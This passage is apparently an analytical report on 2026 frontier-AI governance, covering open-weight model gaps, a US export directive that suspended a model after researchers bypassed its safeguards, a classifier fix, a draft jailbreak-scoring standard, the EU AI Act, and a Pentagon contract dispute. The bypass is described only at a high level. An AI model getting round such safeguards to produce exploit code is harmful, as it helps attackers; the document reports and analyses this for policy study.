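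The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's hosting setup also limited which tests the two institutes could run, so its overall score rests on one set of 41 tasks, all involving known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. This makes its score less certain than the other models' scores.

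Kimi K3.1 Pro soon made these results out of date. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the new model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found the company's account unusually frank for a product launch. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people who have the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse requests, so Moonshot had to act before the release. Missing knowledge is probably harder to restore, but the 81% score suggests that the model kept most of its knowledge of cyberattacks.

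By December, American, Chinese and French companies had all released large open-weight models. Amazon published one of the broadest comparisons on 1 December, when it launched its own, Ergo. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (public coding test) | AI SWE (Amazon's private coding test) | Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
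| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 69.2 | 55.3 | 7.3 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every closed model on the public test but falls at least 20 points behind the two newer ones on the private coding test. Ergo may have an advantage on the private tests, since they use tasks from Amazon's own businesses, but that wouldn't explain Kimi's drop. A more likely reason is that developers can train on tasks similar to those in public tests, whether or not they mean to. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

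*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. It counts from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well on a common index to the date the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release on 4 November, and Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. The gap grows until a better open model appears, so by 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. AISI's estimate for hacking was four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

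All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Mistral Large 4 is further back, but Mistral trained it with very little hardware. The company used 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres for about two months, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). If each chip is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, that is roughly 0.5% of the computing capacity OpenAI was using in December 2025. When Mistral released the weights in late October, it called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but its comparison included Kimi K3 and not K3.1 Pro, whose weights weren't out yet. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) judged the model weaker than the best open Chinese models. In Amazon's full comparison, it is roughly level with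 GPT-5.5, ahead on some tests and behind on others.

Amazon has a commercial reason to give Ergo away. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company optimised the model for its own chips. Amazon can therefore make money from renting out machines even if it charges nothing for the weights.

### Who has the capability after a release?

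Open weights don't fit neatly into either reading of "capability holder". A ministry that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines has a model about three months behind the public frontier. The ministry can adapt the model and keep its data private, and no supplier can withdraw the model. But it can't produce the next model, so it isn't a builder. Inviting only builders to negotiations would leave out many actors that can do a lot with a finished model, such as attack poorly defended networks.

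Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, and neither can a home state with the power to coerce it. China could stop Moonshot from publishing its next model, but it couldn't retrieve the copies of Kimi K3 already downloaded. Licences still bind some users. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Mistral restricts companies that want to sell hosting of Large 4. Such terms may work against a large company with a public product, but they won't stop a foreign intelligence agency.

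Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights to strong encryption, which the United States tried to keep from foreigners in the 1990s. The controls failed because people could copy and share the software at almost no cost, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000. Open weights are also easy to copy, but running them can take far more hardware. Encryption ran on an ordinary computer, while one full installation of Kimi K3 needs 64 AI chips. OpenAI had enough chips in December 2025 for about 27,000 such installations.

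Governments with power over chips and data centres can limit how widely people use an open model, even though they can't remove it from circulation. They are much less likely to stop a single installation, and if smaller models keep improving, useful ones will need fewer chips.

The developer and its home state have the most control before the weights are released. Moonshot left 11 days between presenting Kimi K3 and releasing it. Mistral planned to test Large 4 for about three weeks with developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities. International rules could require a delay like this and set who may block a release during it. After the release, the rules would have to apply to everyone who has a copy.

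## Who decides which users and countries get the strongest models?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic says the model has found thousands of flaws. Anthropic kept the weights and chose about 50 organisations to use the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had an equally strong model.

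By the end of June the US government had a large say in which users and countries got the strongest models. It had objected to new Glasswing members, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners' access to two newer models, and persuaded OpenAI to release a model to a small group first.

### Europe waits, and Washington objects

European authorities had good reason to want Mythos Preview, since European banks and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones. They asked for access, but no European law entitled the authorities to earlier access than Anthropic chose to give, and the company offered the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, around 1 June, nearly two months after the announcement.

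Britain had closer contact with Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on the company's next public model, Fable 5, before its launch in June. It probably helped that the institute had enough technical staff to do useful work for the company in return.

In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the list, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House could only object then, because the government had no licensing scheme for models and had never treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. But Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude and had reason to avoid another.

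The objection didn't hold for long. Before launching Mythos 5 on 9 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to the announcements collected on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Anthropic still decided who got access, but it was now consulting the government. It wrote in its launch post that it planned to deploy Mythos 5 through Glasswing "in collaboration with the US government".

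### The June 2 order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a way for developers to show the government their strongest models early.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can hack. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

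Under the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to *other* trusted partners, though press reports usually describe them as the period before public release. The government can therefore see a model more than 30 days before the public does. A developer that planned to give partners a model on 1 October and the public on 1 November could hand it to the government on 1 September. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for access up to 90 days ahead, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE cites.

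The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. So the government wanted to spread the strongest models among American defenders as well as inspect them.

All of this is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An analysis on the website Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created such a requirement without a law from Congress authorising it.

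The denial covers only what "this section" authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers departments already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and Mythos 5 has fewer.

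Researchers at Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Mayer Brown cites public reports that a US company raised concerns of this kind with senior officials. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign staff in the United States, use either model.

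Under the "deemed exports" rule in US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

The directive left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably identify them in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. Suppose a bank in Texas uses Fable 5 through the API. Anthropic can see that requests come from the bank's account, but not who typed them. That could be a Canadian engineer in Toronto or an Indian engineer on a work visa in Dallas. Blocking foreign internet addresses would stop the Canadian but not the Indian. Even checking passports wouldn't be enough, because the export regulations don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling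 precedent it sets*, and mistakes could bring heavy penalties.

The White House and Anthropic describe the hours before the letter very differently. According to the Atlantic Council article, an unnamed senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and had used export controls only as "a last resort". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the action a misunderstanding and says the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Before launch, the company had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government and others.

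The government could make its case even if the Amazon report wasn't alarming in itself. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards separated it from Fable 5, and Amazon's researchers had got past some of those within days. An official who didn't know how much further an attacker could go might reasonably have wanted the model offline until somebody found out.

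Anthropic replied that its safeguards against dangerous requests had held. It blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, so some bypasses reach only harmless material, and it said the Amazon bypass was one of these. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon tests, weaker models including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration attack.

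The test results are strong evidence about the particular bypass if the tests were fair, but Anthropic ran them and had a commercial interest in putting the product back on sale. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government never published a technical case that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore access to the model for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

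The model with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if the main problem was knowing who the users were, because the government could approve a short list of known organisations but nobody could vet the general public.

Fable 5 needed a technical fix, so Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each exchange and blocks those that look dangerous. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also interferes more often with ordinary coding and debugging, so the settlement left customers with a slightly worse product.

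The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards in place on 12 June.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

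The government needed only a few hours to stop access. Producing a version of Fable 5 that it would accept for sale took more than two weeks, and Anthropic's engineers did the work. The government could contribute evidence, testers and pressure, but it couldn't have built the classifier without the model and the people who understood it. Anthropic could have spent those weeks building nationality checks and then sold Fable 5 only to Americans, but it would have lost its foreign customers.

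Besides the classifier and the promises to Lutnick on security and future releases, Anthropic offered officials early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a large allocation of computing power. It describes some of this as continuing nearly two years of joint work. But with its main product offline, Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse, and it is hard to say how much it would have offered otherwise.

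Anthropic also began drafting a common standard for judging jailbreaks, as people call techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores four things:

| Criterion | A high score means | The Amazon bypass, on Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do things that other tools don't allow | Low: weaker models did the same |
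| Breadth | The method works for many kinds of attack | Low: one narrow behaviour |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little skill | Unclear |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily learn the method | Unclear |

The scores in the last column come from applying the draft, not from Anthropic. On this scale, the bypass would probably not have justified a recall. But the companies that sell the models are writing the scale, and a government may worry more than they do about a low chance of disaster. Anthropic says it wants regulation to make the rules binding, and that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

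### OpenAI's limited launch

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

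OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to what it called trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording doesn't make clear whether officials could remove a partner, but Axios' source called the partners government-approved. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that this was bad news and that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026), but considered it the best route to a wider release.

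The wider release came on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions, a White House official disputed that OpenAI had needed clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

Eight days earlier, Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire. Both statements can be true, because Fable 5 was under a licence requirement and GPT-5.6 never was. But another developer reading them would have trouble telling whether it needed approval.

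The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the Anthropic directive is an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI knew two weeks before its launch what could happen to a company that officials considered uncooperative. The think tank is critical of the administration, but Adam Thierer of R Street, which favors free markets, also speaks of de facto licensing, so the complaint isn't confined to Trump's usual opponents.

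OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, since a gradual launch also lets a company find problems while the model has few users. No company has tested the theory by refusing a request and releasing its model anyway. However, the companies lack some protections that a formal licensing law would normally give them, namely published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal.

### Was the directive lawful?

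The government didn't publish Lutnick's first letter, so early commentators had to guess its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* inferred that it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It said Commerce often uses private "is-informed" letters under that law, for instance to tell chip companies that sales to a particular Chinese buyer need a licence because of possible links to weapons of mass destruction.

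The inference about the statute was right, but the letter didn't rely on weapons of mass destruction. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

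Both give the government some support. Under the Act, one way to impose an interim control is to inform a single person that they need a licence. Mayer Brown also thinks the public record provides some factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence, given what these models can reportedly do.

The first difficulty is that it's unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Export law covers goods, software and technology, and defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's letter doesn't identify that item. The regulations list "models" as a form that technology can take, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and almost certainly didn't refer to chatbots. By contrast, the Biden administration's January 2025 rule applied to model weights, which are files that someone can send abroad.

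In June, foreign users of Fable 5 typed requests and received answers, but nobody sent the model's weights abroad. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and all three were still on the bureau's website after the directive. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS doesn't already have it.

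The government could respond that the opinions concerned ordinary business software, and that a model capable of writing a new cyberattack gives its user something closer to technical know-how. On that argument, the export would be the model's answer rather than access to the model. This would support a directive against dangerous answers better than a broader one that also blocked foreign users' harmless requests, such as for a cooking recipe.

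Another problem with the military intelligence rule is that it concerns particular countries and users, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown calls this breadth unprecedented. A Danish schoolteacher is not an obvious risk to American security, although the government could argue that Anthropic had no way to tell her from a Chinese intelligence officer.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, soon asked a judge to cancel the directive, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Act. But Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the ordinary law by which courts review government agencies, so a challenger has to show something closer to a plain lack of authority. And once Commerce had withdrawn the directive, there was little left to cancel. A court may therefore never decide whether the directive was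 lawful, and the government could issue another one like it.

The Atlantic Council article proposes rules for future restrictions on models. Commerce would publish the criteria for restricting a model, and CAISI would do the safety review, because it already tests models under agreements with developers. BIS could act only on CAISI's written finding. An emergency order would go to congressional committees within 48 hours and expire after 30 days unless there was new evidence. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so the 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened them, but a written finding would have given Anthropic something to contest.

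### An unpublished framework

In early August, officials finished the framework that the June 2 order required, and they presented it to companies at the White House on August 4. They decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended the presentation or saw drafts.

The framework reportedly applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. A source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) says neither term is clearly defined. Companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they will launch. During the review, they keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit their employees' use of it.

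If the report is right, that last condition would restrict developers' own use of their models as well as customers' access. A developer that uses its newest model to write code and run experiments would lose some of that help for up to a month. The condition would also address a risk that reviews before public release tend to miss, because a company can run a dangerous model internally long before releasing it.

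Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. That excludes the Chinese open models that worry many people in Washington, though a voluntary American scheme could hardly have covered them anyway. American companies that publish weights can't tell whether the exemption helps them. They avoid the review, but some fear that customers will prefer models that look government-approved.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the text and sent joint comments, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They reportedly asked the government not to interfere with A/B testing, in which a company compares versions of a model during development.

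Some secrecy is defensible, because publishing a set of hacking tests could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass or fail them. Hiding the definitions and procedures is harder to justify. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish the framework "baffling", according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

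The clearest known use of the framework since August is the review of OpenAI's Astra, the first model that the company rated "critical" for its hacking ability. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman called the review a "productive process" in an interview with Lutnick, a setting that may have discouraged criticism. The public doesn't know what the reviewers tested, or whether they asked for changes. Earlier reviews were less formal. Google, for example, gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July.

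Attempts to see the rules have failed so far. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that they were still unpublished on 10 September. Later that month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the records. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

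The testers' independence is also unclear. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that CAISI staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Closer contact could speed up decisions, but it could also make it harder for a technical team to tell the White House that a model is safe when officials want a reason to restrict it, or unsafe when they want to allow it.

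For other countries, the most important unanswered question is whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner, which Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) couldn't establish. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so he or she isn't a neutral observer, but the question is fair. A European agency that wants early access to a hacking model may have to persuade both the developer and officials in Washington without being able to read the rules.

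### What Europe can do with its market

The European Union has no developer of its own at the level of OpenAI or Anthropic, but it has a large market and a law about who may sell in it. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk" and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The strongest American models are far above this threshold, while the Swiss model Apertus is just below it.

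The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model through an API, the source code or other technical means. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

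The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. When European authorities were asking for Mythos Preview in April, most of the duties already applied to developers, but the Commission had no power to fine them.

| | US directive of June 2026 | EU AI Act powers since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Foreign users everywhere, and in practice all users | Users in the EU, unless the developer changes the model for everyone |
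| Speed | Hours | Probably weeks or months |
| Reasons | In a private letter with few details | In a formal decision, after hearing the company |
| Review | Courts have a limited role | The company can go to the EU's courts |

The EU's procedure is slower and fairer. It also allows the kind of settlement Anthropic reached in Washington. The Commission can hold a structured dialogue with a developer and make the company's promises binding by a formal decision. Since developers prefer to maintain one version of a model, a new safeguard they train for the EU may well reach users in other countries too.

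But the Commission can't order a company to offer its best model in Europe. The Act lets the EU keep a model out, which doesn't help the Europeans who asked for access to Mythos Preview. The Act also mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may never cover a model that a developer keeps for a few American partners.

Fable 5 might give the Commission a way around part of this. It has been on sale worldwide since July and has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The Commission could argue that its power to evaluate a model on the EU market extends to the model without Fable's safeguards. This reading of the Act is plausible, but no court has tested it. If the argument succeeded, the Commission could examine the model for compliance, but a European hospital or power company still couldn't use it to look for flaws in its own systems.

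The US government could also block the Commission's access to a model. If the Commission demanded access while an export directive like the one in June was in force, the developer would need an American licence to comply. Without one, it would risk a European fine if it refused and prosecution in the US if it complied. The obvious way to avoid both would be to withdraw the model from the EU, which would leave Europeans with even less access than before.

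## What can a home government make a developer do?

In June the US government got Anthropic to stop serving foreigners. A home government may also want a developer to do work for it, such as providing a military model without the developer's restrictions. US officials have six main ways to press for such work, from the mildest to the most forceful.

| Lever | What the law requires | Can it compel work? |
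|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Nothing, as long as officials don't coerce anyone's speech | No |
| Purchasing terms | A contract that both sides accept | Only the work in the contract |
| Exclusion from contracts | A formal finding under a procurement law | No, but it makes refusal expensive |
| Defense Production Act | An order that serves national defence | Yes for products the company already sells, doubtful for others |
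| Equity stake | Usually the company's agreement | Only as far as votes or attached terms allow |
| Nationalisation | An act of Congress and fair compensation | It transfers the company, but the staff can resign |

### Requests

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency also wanted the companies to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. Both companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

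On 5 December the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Restricting access may be a partial concession, since it goes some way towards the small team that the agency reportedly wanted.

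The agency has no general power to order private researchers to stop. It can ask for a secrecy order on a patent application. It did so in 1978 for a University of Wisconsin computer scientist's encryption device, but the government withdrew the order within months after protests. In the 1980s the agency relied on cryptographers to send it their papers voluntarily before publication, and some did. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser doubts that slowing the research would help now. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she favours careful disclosure but says nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

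OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 suggests that a request carries more weight when the official behind it could take harsher action. However, the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not suppress speech they dislike by threatening to use their regulatory powers.

### The Pentagon's terms

Like any other customer, a government that buys AI can set conditions, and the supplier can refuse them. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Relations were good at the time. The Department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats these facts as undisputed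 in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

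In autumn 2025 the Department demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the clause would have given the Department the residual rights over how it used Claude. For example, Congress has never clearly banned combining location data from commercial brokers into profiles of millions of Americans, so Anthropic would probably have had no say if analysts had wanted to use Claude for this.

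Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that surveillance law dated from before AI could process so much data. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

The Department saw the two exceptions as a private veto over military operations. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, stated in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, and wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, based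 on media reports in the court record. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. Still, a commander could reasonably want to settle such questions before an operation.

The contract was worth $100 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of 2026, so losing it would not have hurt the company much. Hegseth therefore threatened more than cancellation. On 24 February he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

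Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### Exclusion from contracts

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

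Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. The Department relied on two procurement laws, which the company had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252 (enacted 2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How | Sabotage, malicious functions or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or otherwise manipulating a product |
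| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | Judge set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Judges upheld the exclusion 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

The measures threatened far more than one contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about them, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures remained in effect.

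In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The best evidence came from the government's own documents, including a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, the morning after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here". That email is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage American weapons.

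Lin also found the technical case weak. Michael had warned of hidden backdoors and of changes to the model during a war. But a Claude model doesn't change once it is deployed, and Anthropic can't access it. The government eventually accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic. Lin ruled that the Department could choose any vendor it liked but couldn't impose sanctions this broad.

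The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the Department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. He gave three reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and the argument over the overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

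The majority didn't think Anthropic had bad intentions, but it held that the law doesn't require any. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow something. CCIA is a trade association that backed Anthropic in the case. On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task has manipulated the product to deny a function, whatever its motive. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Department can't keep using old versions forever.

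This reasoning treats a developer's ability to build limits into a model as the risk. Every frontier developer has that ability and uses it. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, and would have trouble explaining why it doesn't "manipulate" them in the same sense. The Department would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, but the majority let it make a "clean break" from Claude without examining each use.

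The majority is right that a military relying on a supplier's next model depends on what the supplier trains into it, but the connection to this dispute is weak. Anthropic's two exceptions were contract terms, and at least one of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic then helped fix the problem. The Department also tests each version before using it, and Lin found nothing in its records to explain why testing wouldn't catch a hidden limit.

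One possible explanation is that testing can't cover every situation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That is a real problem, but it applies equally to whichever company replaces Anthropic.

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. She didn't think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026),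 in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The two courts also disagreed about whether the Department had acted because of Anthropic's speech. The majority held that the Department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. The Department may have had both motives. The refusal explains why it wanted another supplier, but not why Hegseth told contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

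On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It complained, among other things, that an American company had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Department had sent its supporting materials only on 19 March, after the exclusion. The majority called any error harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth and lost. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, a suggestive but small sample.

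For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban.

### Would a state tolerate a private weapon?

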